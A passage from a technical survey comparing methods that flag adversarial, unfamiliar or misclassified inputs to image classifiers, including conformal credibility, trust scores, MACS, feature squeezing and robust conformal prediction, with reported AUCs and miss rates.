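Here the 1 in the numerator is added to the count, not to the score. In the cat example, the credibilities become 8/11 = 0.73 and 2/11 = 0.18. Without the correction, a genuine input gets a p-value of 0 if it is the oddest of the eleven, which can happen one time in eleven. With 750 calibration examples, it happens about once in 751, so the omission hardly matters in Papernot and McDaniel's tests.

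The argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. If the calibration photographs were taken by day and the new ones at night, exchangeability fails, and the new input is no longer equally likely to take each rank.

The guarantee limits a filter's false alarms. Credibility is the largest p-value of any label, so it can't be lower than the true label's p-value. A filter that rejects every input with a credibility of 0.05 or less will therefore reject at most about 5% of genuine inputs on average. Setting up the filter requires no examples of attacks, but the guarantee doesn't cover how many attacks it would catch.

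A credibility of 0.05 is a p-value, not a 5% chance that the label is right. If no scores are tied, the p-values of genuine inputs for their true labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them are below 0.1 although nothing is wrong with those inputs. Shafer and Vovk make the general point that "confidence says less than probability". The 95% coverage of a prediction set describes the procedure before anyone sees the data, and may no longer apply once a particular set is known. For example, an empty set is certainly wrong, and a set containing every label is certainly right.

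### Tests on digits, house numbers and traffic signs

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. Their networks were small, with three convolutional layers and one or two final layers. They set k to 75 and held back 750 test images for calibration, or 850 for GTSRB because it has more classes.

Letting the neighbours choose the label barely changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST, from 90.6% to 90.9% on SVHN and from 93.4% to 93.6% on GTSRB. Carrara's group had expected neighbours to do worse, but the group worked with 1,000 classes and one layer at a time.

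Papernot and McDaniel evaluated the credibility scores with reliability diagrams, which group predictions by confidence and show what share of each group is right. In a well-calibrated system, predictions with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 should be right about 75% of the time. They acknowledge that softmax seemed better than DkNN by this standard, but point out that softmax gave nearly every test image a confidence above 0.8, whereas credibility scores were spread over more of the scale on harder data such as SVHN.

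A stronger defence is that a reliability diagram is the wrong test for credibility, which is a p-value. Suppose half of the SVHN images had a credibility below 0.5. DkNN mislabels only 9.1% of the images, so even if every mistake fell in that half, 82% of the predictions there would be right. A method that ranks inputs correctly against genuine examples will therefore look badly underconfident on the diagram whenever the classifier is accurate. Credibility is calibrated as a rank, and anyone who needs the probability of a correct answer has to estimate it separately.

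Credibility did help find mislabelled test images. Papernot and McDaniel searched for images where DkNN gave high credibility to a label other than the official one. They found a 4 labelled as a 9 in MNIST and a 5 labelled as a 1 in SVHN, along with several ambiguous images. The same search found no mislabelled traffic signs.

The unfamiliar inputs were letters from A to J (NotMNIST) for the digit network, objects and animals from CIFAR-10 for the house-number network, and the ordinary test images rotated by 45 degrees for both. The table gives the average scores.

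| Network | Unfamiliar input | Softmax confidence | DkNN credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 images | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

Papernot and McDaniel conclude that credibility is better calibrated on such inputs. The credibility values are low, given that genuine inputs should average about 0.5 or more. But the comparison with softmax is less clear than it looks in the table, because the two scores have different scales. Softmax confidence also drops, from above 0.8 on most genuine images to about a third on letters. The averages don't show which score would separate the two groups better, and measuring that would require the AUC.

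The attacks were FGSM, BIM and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner. For FGSM and BIM, the perturbation budgets were 0.25 on MNIST, 0.05 on SVHN and 0.1 on GTSRB, presumably with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives the percentage of attacked images classified correctly, first by the plain network and then by DkNN.

| Dataset | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.1 → 54.9 | 0.7 → 16.8 | 0.7 → 94.4 |
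| SVHN | 9.3 → 28.6 | 4.7 → 17.9 | 4.7 → 80.5 |
| GTSRB | 12.3 → 22.3 | 6.5 → 13.6 | 3.0 → 74.5 |

DkNN recovers most of the labels under Carlini-Wagner but few under BIM, probably because BIM moves the representations further. Papernot and McDaniel ran Carlini-Wagner with its confidence margin set to zero, so its objective did not reward going beyond the decision boundary, and most of the neighbours still belonged to the true class. BIM went further, and Papernot and McDaniel suggest that its images take on some characteristics of the wrong class, which would also explain why they often fool other networks. A higher margin would have made Carlini-Wagner a harder test.

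In the lower layers, the 75 neighbours of an attacked image had a wider variety of labels than the neighbours of a clean image. Papernot and McDaniel interpret this as ambiguity that the later layers amplify into a wrong answer.

When DkNN does not recover the true label, credibility must be low enough to flag the mistake. On GTSRB it was below 0.5 for most attacked images, while softmax confidence in the wrong class was often above 0.9 for FGSM and BIM. This clearly improves on softmax, but 0.5 is not a usable threshold because up to half of all genuine images could also fall below it. The diagrams show that credibility is lower under attack, but they do not give a detection rate at an acceptable number of false alarms.

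### Ratios of distances

DkNN counts labels and ignores how far away the neighbours are. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a score that uses distances and needs no calibration set. Their trust score compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class:

ξ(x) = d(x, nearest other class) / d(x, predicted class)

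The distance to a class is the distance to its closest training example. If an image is at a distance of 2 from the nearest cat, 1 from the nearest dog and 4 from the nearest fox, the prediction "dog" has a trust score of 2/1 = 2 and the prediction "cat" has a trust score of 1/2 = 0.5. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one.

A single mislabelled or atypical training example could distort such a distance, so Jiang's group first remove the most isolated examples of each class. They measure each example's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the class, normally with k = 10, and drop the fraction with the largest distances.

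Jiang and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and reasonably well-separated classes, a high trust score implies that the classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible given the same inputs, and a low score implies that it disagrees. A high score doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because if two classes overlap heavily, even the Bayes-optimal classifier often errs. They describe the result as predicting when a classifier makes an unreasonable decision.

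On five small standard datasets, the trust score identified correct and incorrect predictions more precisely than the classifiers' own confidence did, whether the classifier was a neural network, a random forest or logistic regression. The advantage shrank as a network became more accurate. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 the score gave little or no improvement, and Jiang's group call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. They computed the score on the logits and on the layer before them, with and without PCA, and saw little difference. The method therefore did worst on high-dimensional images, the usual targets of adversarial attacks.

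One weakness of the formula is that an input at distances of 1 and 2 from the two closest classes gets the same score as one at 100 and 200, although the second resembles nothing in the training data. Any method that only counts neighbours, including DkNN, has the same problem. DkNN assigns low credibility to letters, which shows that the neighbours of unfamiliar inputs often disagree, but the method does not guarantee this.

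*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) measures the input's similarity to the nearest training examples in each class, then combines these similarities with the classifier's class probabilities into one trustworthiness score. This makes sense if the similarities and probabilities contain different information. The shrinking advantage of the plain trust score suggests that they do, but only partly.

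### Calibrating the ratio

A trust score of 2 is still uncalibrated, but it can be calibrated in the same way as a neighbour count. *CONFINE* (Huang, Lala and Jha, 2024) does almost exactly this. Its nonconformity score for a label is the average distance to the k nearest training examples with that label, divided by the average distance to the k nearest with any other label. With k = 1, this is the reciprocal of the trust score.

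CONFINE uses activations from a single layer, usually the one just before the final classification. Huang and colleagues object that searching every layer, as DkNN does, takes too much computation in deep networks and lowers accuracy. Papernot and McDaniel found no such loss of accuracy in their three small networks, so it must depend on the network or the task. CONFINE also removes training examples that the network misclassifies, and Huang and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 3.6% over the original networks.

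Vellore and Jha adapted CONFINE to BERT and RoBERTa, two families of language models that classify text. Their results show a limit of the guarantee, which is that it holds only on average over all inputs. Suppose 90% of inputs belong to one class and 10% to another. If the prediction set always contains the true label for the first class but does so only half the time for the second, overall coverage is 95% and the guarantee still holds.

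Something similar happened with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. A very small BERT model answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose answer was "false", so it was right on only 26.8% of them. Coverage looked fine over all questions but was far too low for the "false" ones. Average credibility was only slightly lower on those questions (0.58) than on the "true" ones (0.65), even though the model got most of them wrong. Vellore and Jha attribute this to the model's representations, which put both kinds of question so close together that many nearby examples support a wrong answer.

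The standard remedy is to compare each candidate label only with calibration examples of that label, which makes the guarantee hold for each class separately. On BoolQ this reduced the gap but did not close it. This approach also leaves fewer calibration examples for each comparison. If 850 examples are split evenly over 43 traffic signs, each class has about 20. The smallest possible corrected p-value is then 1/21, or 0.048, so a filter set to a 1% false-alarm rate would never reject anything.

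Choosing a better layer can help more than using a more sophisticated formula. With the small BERT models, intermediate layers often gave more accurate predictions and smaller sets than the last layer. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) includes information from a language model's layers in the score for each candidate answer and leaves the conformal procedure unchanged. As the rank argument implies, it has the usual guarantee, and any gain comes from ranking the answers better.

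### When an attacker chooses the input

Exchangeability fails as soon as someone alters the input on purpose. The rank argument depends on chance alone deciding where the new score falls among the calibration scores. An attacker searches for an input whose true label gets one of the worst scores, so the 5% no longer applies. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) shows that changes too small to see can reduce coverage drastically.

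This affects a filter differently from a prediction set. A filter's limit on false alarms applies to genuine inputs, so it holds as long as those still resemble the calibration set. The attack breaks exchangeability, which even makes low credibility useful as evidence that the input and its label did not come from the usual source. But an attacker can also get high credibility by raising the wrong label's p-value, as Papernot and McDaniel tried to do by targeting the representations. No theorem limits how often this succeeds.

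Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee for attacks up to a fixed size. Most versions calculate how far such an attack could shift the score, then include every label that might have qualified without it. If an attack can raise a nonconformity score by at most 0.3 and the usual cut-off is 2, the method accepts labels with scores up to 2.3. A true label that would have been in the set without the attack stays in it, but the set may also include more wrong labels.

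The hard part is finding the 0.3. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) describes an early method by Gendler and colleagues that uses randomized smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and builds the score from the average result. If the noise has standard deviation σ, moving the input by an L2 distance of r can change this smoothed score by at most r/σ, for any network. However, *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that later work found the method's formal guarantee invalid, and that the corrected method often returned trivial sets.

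*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* instead uses neural network verifiers, programs that compute limits on a network's output over a range of inputs. According to Zargarbashi and colleagues, verifiers work only for simpler networks and small changes to the input. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses a network built so that a small change in the input can cause only a proportionately small change in the output.

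Smoothing works with any network, but averaging over many noisy copies takes a lot of computation. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) still needs about 70 to 110 copies of each input. Zargarbashi's group use one. They add noise once to every calibration example and once to the new input, run the ordinary procedure, and calculate how far an attack could reduce its coverage. For Gaussian noise, the result is

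coverage under attack ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) − r/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, a nominal coverage of 90% falls to no less than 78%. To keep 90% under attack, the user would set the nominal coverage to 96.3%, and for r = 0.5 to 98.9%. The larger sets are the price of the guarantee.

The noise has to be fresh, because an attacker who knew the exact noise in advance could tailor an input to it. Zargarbashi and colleagues guarantee only average coverage, which is slightly weaker than the guarantee in earlier methods that any input covered before the attack remains covered.

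The radii are small compared with those of the attacks in this field. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph contains 150,528 numbers. If they run from 0 to 1 and an attacker spreads an L2 change of 0.25 evenly over them, each moves by about a sixth of one brightness level, whereas the attacks on InceptionV3 used changes of up to 16 levels. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same L2 change, spread evenly, moves each number by just over one level.

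Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attack the calibration examples too. Stronger attacks on these examples raised coverage on attacked inputs, and a suitable strength kept coverage close to its target over a range of test attacks. Adversarial training made the prediction sets smaller. This method needs no certificate, but the defender has to guess roughly what kind of attack is coming, as with the detectors that use logistic regression.

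With all of these methods, an attacker can still shift the score, but only by a limited amount. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) instead tries to score network traffic using a representation that the attacker's possible changes don't affect, which would make the guarantee exact. This is plausible for traffic because an attacker controls only some features, but it is much harder for images, where an attacker can change every pixel.

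Zargarbashi et al.'s method accepts any score, so in principle it could use DkNN's neighbour counts. The resulting robust set would keep the true label among the candidates, perhaps next to the attacker's label, but would not show whether anyone had altered the input. That may be enough for a user who can act on a short list of labels, though a filter still needs a score that attacks lower.

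## Using one score for attacks, unfamiliar inputs and ordinary mistakes

Carrara's group wanted one authenticity score to detect attacks, unfamiliar inputs and ordinary mistakes. Their results hinted at a conflict between these goals, since the InceptionV3 layer that was best at catching ordinary mistakes was almost useless against the iterated attack. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) claims that a newer score, MACS (Multi-layer Analysis for Confidence Scoring), can do all three, and tests each on the same two networks.

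### How MACS builds its score

MACS first compresses the input to each layer. A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights. MACS uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions that this matrix amplifies most, and keeps only those. For example, if a layer multiplies one coordinate by 3 and another by 0.1, dropping the second loses little because it hardly affects the result. Unlike PCA, this step depends only on the layer's weights, not on the training images.

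Next, MACS sorts the compressed training examples at each layer into clusters, without using their labels. It does this with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as overlapping clouds and gives each example a share of membership in every cloud. To link clusters to labels, MACS counts what share of each cluster's training images belongs to each class. A new image's estimate for class c at that layer is then

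g(c) = Σ (share of class c in cluster i) × (image's membership in cluster i), summed over all clusters i

Suppose one cluster is 80% cats and 20% dogs, and another is 10% cats and 90% dogs. An image with a membership of 0.75 in the first cluster and 0.25 in the second gets a score of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.625 for cat and 0.375 for dog.

Placed side by side, the estimates from all the layers form a classification map, with one row per class and one column per layer. MACS also builds a typical map for each class. It adds up the maps of the training images that the network labelled correctly and with high softmax confidence, then rescales every column to sum to one. The score is the cosine similarity between the new image's map G and the typical map P of the predicted class:

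s = Σ P·G / ( ‖P‖ × ‖G‖ )

The sum runs over all entries of the two maps, and ‖P‖ is the square root of the sum of P's squared entries. The table shows some maps for two classes and three layers. The network predicts "dog" every time.

| Map | Layer 1 (cat, dog) | Layer 2 (cat, dog) | Layer 3 (cat, dog) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Genuine dog | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.99 |
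| Altered cat | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.79 |
| Borderline image | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.94 |

For the altered cat, the products add up to 1.54 and the two maps have lengths of 1.42 and 1.37, so the score is 1.54 / (1.42 × 1.37) = 0.79. Most of the drop comes from layer 2, where the image still looks like a cat.

The map resembles the lists of class distances that Carrara's group fed to an LSTM, but MACS needs no examples of attacks. Like the neighbour score, MACS is probably weak on classes that look alike, because the typical maps of a jeep and a pickup truck are unlikely to differ much.

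### Where softmax is ahead, and where it fails

Capelli and colleagues adapted two image classifiers to CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. VGG16, a convolutional network, reached 77.0% accuracy, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 reached 86.6%. MACS used 13 layers of VGG16 and 25 of ViT-B/16. The attacks were BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, all designed to produce any wrong label. BIM and PGD could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. The researchers counted only attacks that succeeded on images the network had classified correctly. The unfamiliar inputs were photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and places (Places365).

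The table compares MACS with softmax confidence and with feature squeezing, which filters the image and measures how much the network's output changes. All figures are AUCs.

| Input to detect | VGG16: softmax | MACS | Filtering | ViT-B/16: softmax | MACS | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Places365 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
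| SVHN | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| BIM | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| PGD | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| DeepFool | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Under PGD attacks, softmax confidence is no better than guessing on VGG16 and barely better on ViT-B/16, while MACS scores 0.79 on VGG16 and 0.87 on ViT-B/16. On ordinary mistakes, softmax confidence scores higher than MACS, by 0.04 on VGG16 and 0.03 on ViT-B/16.

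The borderline image in the worked example suggests why. It follows the typical dog map until the last layer, where "dog" only just wins. If the network's output is similarly close, softmax confidence will be about 0.55, a clear warning. The MACS score is still 0.94 because only one of three columns is unusual, and with 13 or 25 columns, one unusual column would lower the score even less. Ordinary mistakes often follow this pattern. A PGD image shows nearly the opposite pattern, with a confident output and a conflict in earlier layers that appears in the map but not in the softmax confidence. Capelli's group explained softmax's lead more simply, saying that the network is the best judge of its own certainty and other methods only approximate it.

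Softmax does well on Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool because both attacks, as configured here, stopped just past the decision boundary.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, October 2026) is an independent comparison that doesn't include MACS but reports an even worse failure of softmax confidence. On 14 networks for CIFAR-10, softmax confidence detected ordinary mistakes with an AUC of 0.920. Against PGD attacks with budgets of 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels, its AUC was 0.370, 0.105 and 0.023.

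The last figure is an almost complete reversal, so a detector could catch almost all of these attacks by flagging unusually *high* confidence. But it would then reject the network's best predictions and accept its ordinary mistakes, so detecting these attacks conflicts directly with catching mistakes. Setting both a lower and an upper limit on confidence would avoid this conflict only until the attacker learned to stop at a normal level.

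### Reading the logits instead

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so some failures of softmax confidence might come from that step rather than from the logits themselves. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) tested this by training a small three-layer network to predict from the logits alone whether the classifier's answer is right. In their digit classifier, the largest logit averaged 16.5 for correctly classified digits, 10.8 under BIM, 8.8 under FGSM and 3.4 under DeepFool. They suggest that an attack can lower the other classes' logits more easily than it can raise the wrong class's.

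The table gives their AUCs for a CIFAR-10 classifier, with Jiang's trust score for comparison. The mistakes came from images partly covered by a black square.

| Input to detect | Softmax | Trust score | Network on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 0.676 | 0.658 | 0.698 |
| BIM | 0.144 | 0.561 | 0.979 |
| FGSM | 0.895 | 0.907 | 0.944 |
| DeepFool | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.890 |

The rise from 0.144 to 0.979 on BIM is striking for a detector that uses only ten numbers per image. It also reached AUCs of at least 0.99 on unfamiliar images. However, Aigrain and Detyniecki trained it on 700 examples of every kind of bad input in the test, which they consider one of its main drawbacks.

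The energy score, which uses the level of the logits without any training, does much worse. It is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 it is 2.41, and subtracting 10 from each logit lowers it to −7.59 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In Kalita and Singh's tests, the energy score's AUC against PGD was 0.366, 0.106 and 0.022, almost the same as softmax's. PGD must have raised the overall level of the logits in those networks, the opposite of what happened in the digit classifier. The logits contain useful information about an attack, but the direction they move depends on the attack and the network, so a detector may have to learn it from examples.

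### Why simple filtering works

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in 2018, runs the network on the original image and on filtered copies, then measures how much the outputs differ. It uses no hidden activations. If the original gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a filtered copy gives 0.2 and 0.8, the absolute differences add up to 1.4. A stable prediction would give a total near 0. Capelli's group used filters that reduce the number of brightness levels, replace each pixel with the median of its surroundings, or average pixels whose surroundings look alike.

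Filtering beats MACS on three of the four attacks on VGG16, with the largest margin, 0.12, on PGD. On ViT-B/16, MACS beats filtering on every attack except Carlini-Wagner.

Kalita and Singh work out when a check of this kind can help. Let γ be the gap between the two highest logits, and Δ the list of changes that a filter makes to the logits. They prove that the label can change only if

γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

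If the top two logits are 5 and 3, the filter has to close a gap γ of 2. The shortest change lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 1, so its length is √2, exactly the limit. Since the network's output already contains γ, the check adds information only if the filter changes correct and incorrect predictions by different amounts when their gaps are the same.

Among unaltered images with similar gaps, the size of Δ barely separated right from wrong predictions (AUC 0.515). An attack, however, makes the gap itself misleading, and a filter that removes part of the perturbation can expose this.

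The same paper measures how stable the label and confidence are, and how far the late activations move, under six mild changes such as a slight rotation or blur. The table shows the AUC on the 14 networks, with PGD budgets in brightness levels.

| Score | PGD, 2 | PGD, 4 | PGD, 8 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
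| Stability of label and confidence | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Movement of late activations | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 | 0.768 | 0.811 |

Movement of the late activations was the best score for detecting PGD attacks at every budget, but the worst for detecting unfamiliar inputs from SVHN. For ordinary mistakes, label and confidence stability reached 0.904, slightly below softmax, and took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

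Kalita and Singh also attacked the stability score with an informed version of PGD that penalises instability. At a budget of 8 levels, a light penalty reduced the share of successful attacks from 100% to 86% and the AUC from 0.76 to 0.67. A heavy penalty reduced the AUC to 0.05, but only 9% of those attacks changed the label, so most of the images that escaped detection kept their original label. The light penalty is more worrying because most of its attacks succeeded and they were harder to detect. They tried only one kind of informed attack, with 20 steps, and a stronger one might be better at both changing the label and escaping detection.

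Filtering can also be slow. The version Capelli's group used added about 290 times the network's own running time on VGG16 and 180 times on ViT-B/16, mostly because of the third filter. MACS added 2.8 times on VGG16 and 0.95 on ViT-B/16.

### Mahalanobis distance on unfamiliar inputs

On unfamiliar images, MACS and softmax score within 0.01 of each other, except on Places365 with ViT-B/16, where MACS leads by 0.04. The Mahalanobis detector can do much better or much worse than both. Capelli and colleagues tried three versions of it. One uses a single late layer. The other two combine many layers, with weights fitted either on the kind of input being tested or on different kinds (the other image collection or the other three attacks).

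| Input to detect | VGG16: one layer | Same kind | Other kinds | ViT-B/16: one layer | Same kind | Other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| SVHN | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| BIM | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| PGD | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
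| DeepFool | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

With ViT-B/16, one layer alone detects photographs of places with an AUC of 0.97. Adding more layers, with weights learned from images of house numbers, reduces this to 0.03. The density detector showed the same reversal in Lee's tests. The drop is smaller for attacks, perhaps because the other three attacks can include one similar to the attack being tested, as BIM is to PGD.

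The distance detects ordinary mistakes poorly. The single-layer version scores 0.46 on VGG16 and 0.72 on ViT-B/16, and fitting the weights on the network's own mistakes gives 0.61 and 0.56. A misclassified photograph can lie well inside the region of the wrong class, where its distance is not unusual.

### One threshold for everything

It isn't known in advance which kind of bad input a deployed system will receive, so Capelli's group set one threshold per method and applied it to every condition. Each threshold wrongly flags 5% of the correctly classified genuine images. They also added corrupted copies of the test images, with noise, blur and similar damage at five strengths. The table gives the percentage of bad inputs that each method *missed*.

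| Input | VGG16: softmax | MACS | Filtering | ViT-B/16: softmax | MACS | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 65 | 63 | 76 | 57 | 55 | 75 |
| Mildest corruption | 81 | 79 | 84 | 84 | 81 | 88 |
| Strongest corruption | 68 | 54 | 70 | 65 | 57 | 73 |
| Places365 | 50 | 44 | 67 | 49 | 40 | 51 |
| SVHN | 57 | 46 | 47 | 34 | 34 | 20 |
| BIM | 82 | 77 | 28 | 69 | 51 | 37 |
| PGD | 85 | 73 | 32 | 71 | 53 | 48 |
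| Carlini-Wagner | 30 | 50 | 16 | 30 | 30 | 16 |
| DeepFool | 19 | 36 | 67 | 30 | 23 | 43 |

These figures are much less encouraging than the AUCs. At this threshold, MACS misses 73% of PGD attacks on VGG16, despite an AUC of 0.79. Softmax no longer leads on ordinary mistakes, where MACS misses two percentage points fewer on both networks.

Capelli and colleagues conclude that MACS offers the best overall trade-off. Averaged over all conditions, it misses 60% on VGG16, the same as filtering and slightly less than softmax (63%). On ViT-B/16 it misses 53%, compared with 57% for filtering and 60% for softmax. But the five levels of corruption make up nearly half of the conditions, and the network presumably still labels many mildly corrupted images correctly, so accepting those isn't clearly an error. Over the four attacks alone, MACS misses 59% on VGG16, softmax 54% and filtering 36%. On ViT-B/16,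 MACS misses 39%, softmax 50% and filtering 36%. Someone mainly worried about these attacks would do better with filtering, if they have the computing power to run it.

None of the tests includes an attacker who knows about MACS. Capelli's group argue that methods based on intermediate activations are more robust by design and that attackers can evade feature squeezing, but they did not try to evade MACS. Every step from the activations to the cosine similarity is smooth, so an attacker could compute the score's gradient and add the score to the attack's objective. The attacker would then need an image that matches the wrong class's typical map at 13 or 25 layers at once, and the experiments don't show how difficult that is.

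### Keeping two scores

A single score has the most trouble detecting both ordinary mistakes and confident attacks. To find mistakes, it must respond when the top classes have similar output probabilities, but an attacker can easily make one class much more probable than the rest. Unfamiliar inputs are less of a problem, since both softmax and activation scores detect many of them. This suggests keeping softmax confidence to detect mistakes and adding a score based on activations or filtering to detect attacks.

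Adding two scores together can hide an attack that separate thresholds would catch. *CORE* (2026) finds that no single score is reliably best across networks and datasets, and adds an energy score to a measure of how well part of the activations fits the predicted class. It puts both on a common scale and describes the sum as a logical OR, in which either anomaly is enough to trigger detection. This works when the other signal is near its normal value. But if an attack raises the confidence signal to 3 standard deviations above normal and lowers the activation signal to 3 below, the sum is 0 and the image looks ordinary. PGD, which raises confidence, could cause this cancellation.

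*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) reduces the problem by giving more weight to whichever signal is beyond its usual range. It combines energy, closeness to a decision boundary, and stability when the image is mirrored or cropped, all calibrated on genuine images only. Against attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector, TriScore had a higher average AUC than 15 other methods on each of four ImageNet networks. Several of the single-signal methods were close to guessing on at least one network, and the network differed between methods. These results are good evidence for combining signals, though again not against an attacker who knows about the detector.

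In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested two separate thresholds, one for whether the input is familiar and one for softmax confidence. They did not test attacks. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of familiar inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, adding a second score raised the best possible F1 from 57.0 to at most 59.2 when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only from 67.4 to 67.7 when they were similar. A second score can't lower the best possible F1, because its threshold can be set to reject nothing.

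Choosing the thresholds before testing makes the test fairer. Li and colleagues set them using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data and then tested on handwritten digits. F1 was 24.4 with softmax alone, 24.9 with an activation-based score alone and 26.0 with both. The pair would have reached 31.9 with thresholds chosen on the test data itself, so poorly placed thresholds lowered F1 by 5.9 points, while adding the second score to softmax raised it by only 1.6. Two thresholds also produce more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 5% of genuine inputs, together they flag between 5% and 10%. A user who can tolerate only 5% in total therefore has to set both to flag fewer inputs, and each will then miss more of the inputs it should catch.

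## What the nearest training examples explain

A detector may pass the inputs it flags to a person, who must decide whether to believe the network's label. A neighbour-based detector can help by showing that person the training images nearest to the input. Papernot and McDaniel call this explanation by example and present it as a benefit of their method, alongside confidence and robustness.

The nearest training examples are those the network represents most similarly to the input. They do not show which features of the image caused the output or which examples shaped the decision during training. Suppose a network labels a sheepdog on a green hillside "sheep", and the nearest training images are sheep on grass. The network represents the dog much as it represents those sheep, but the cause of the label could be the grass, the white coat or both. The network may also have learned to link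 grass with sheep partly because all its training pictures of dogs were taken indoors. Those pictures would then have shaped the decision even though their representations are far from the input's.

### The football and the racket

Papernot and McDaniel applied explanation by example to a case of suspected racial bias. Stock and Cissé had found that a ResNet trained on ImageNet gave the label "basketball" to a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium, possibly because the network associated dark skin with basketball.

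Papernot and McDaniel repeated the test and looked up the ten nearest "basketball" training images in the last hidden layer. Seven showed black players and three showed white players. The basketball was similar in colour to the football and was also in the air, often near the top of the picture. When they cropped the football out of the photograph, the label changed to "racket". The ten nearest images with that label all showed white tennis players against green backgrounds. The players wore white and held one hand in the air, much like Obama in the photograph.

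The crop is better evidence than the neighbours because it changes the input and shows what happens to the output. The man's skin colour was the same in both versions, so it can't have been enough on its own to produce "basketball", though it may have contributed. Papernot and McDaniel only conjecture that the ball was important, and say that this explanation could complement the earlier one. Cropping also changes the framing of the rest of the picture, so even the ball's role is uncertain.

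Seven of the ten neighbours show black players, but we can't infer much from that without knowing what share of the basketball images in the training set do. If the share is 70%, a random draw of ten would also give about seven. All ten neighbours had to be basketball images because the search covered only the predicted class. A direct test of bias would change only the skin colour in the photograph. The neighbours did suggest a good guess about the ball, which could then be tested by cropping the photograph.

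### Influence functions

To find out whether a training example shaped a decision, one could remove it, train the network again and see how the answer changes. With a million examples, that would take a million training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. For a training example z and a test input t, the influence is

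I(z, t) = −∇L(t, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the list of trained weights and L is the loss. The last factor is the gradient of the loss on z, which describes how that loss changes with the weights. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, and so how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the weights. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H estimates how z changes the weights, and the first factor converts that estimate into a change in the loss on t.

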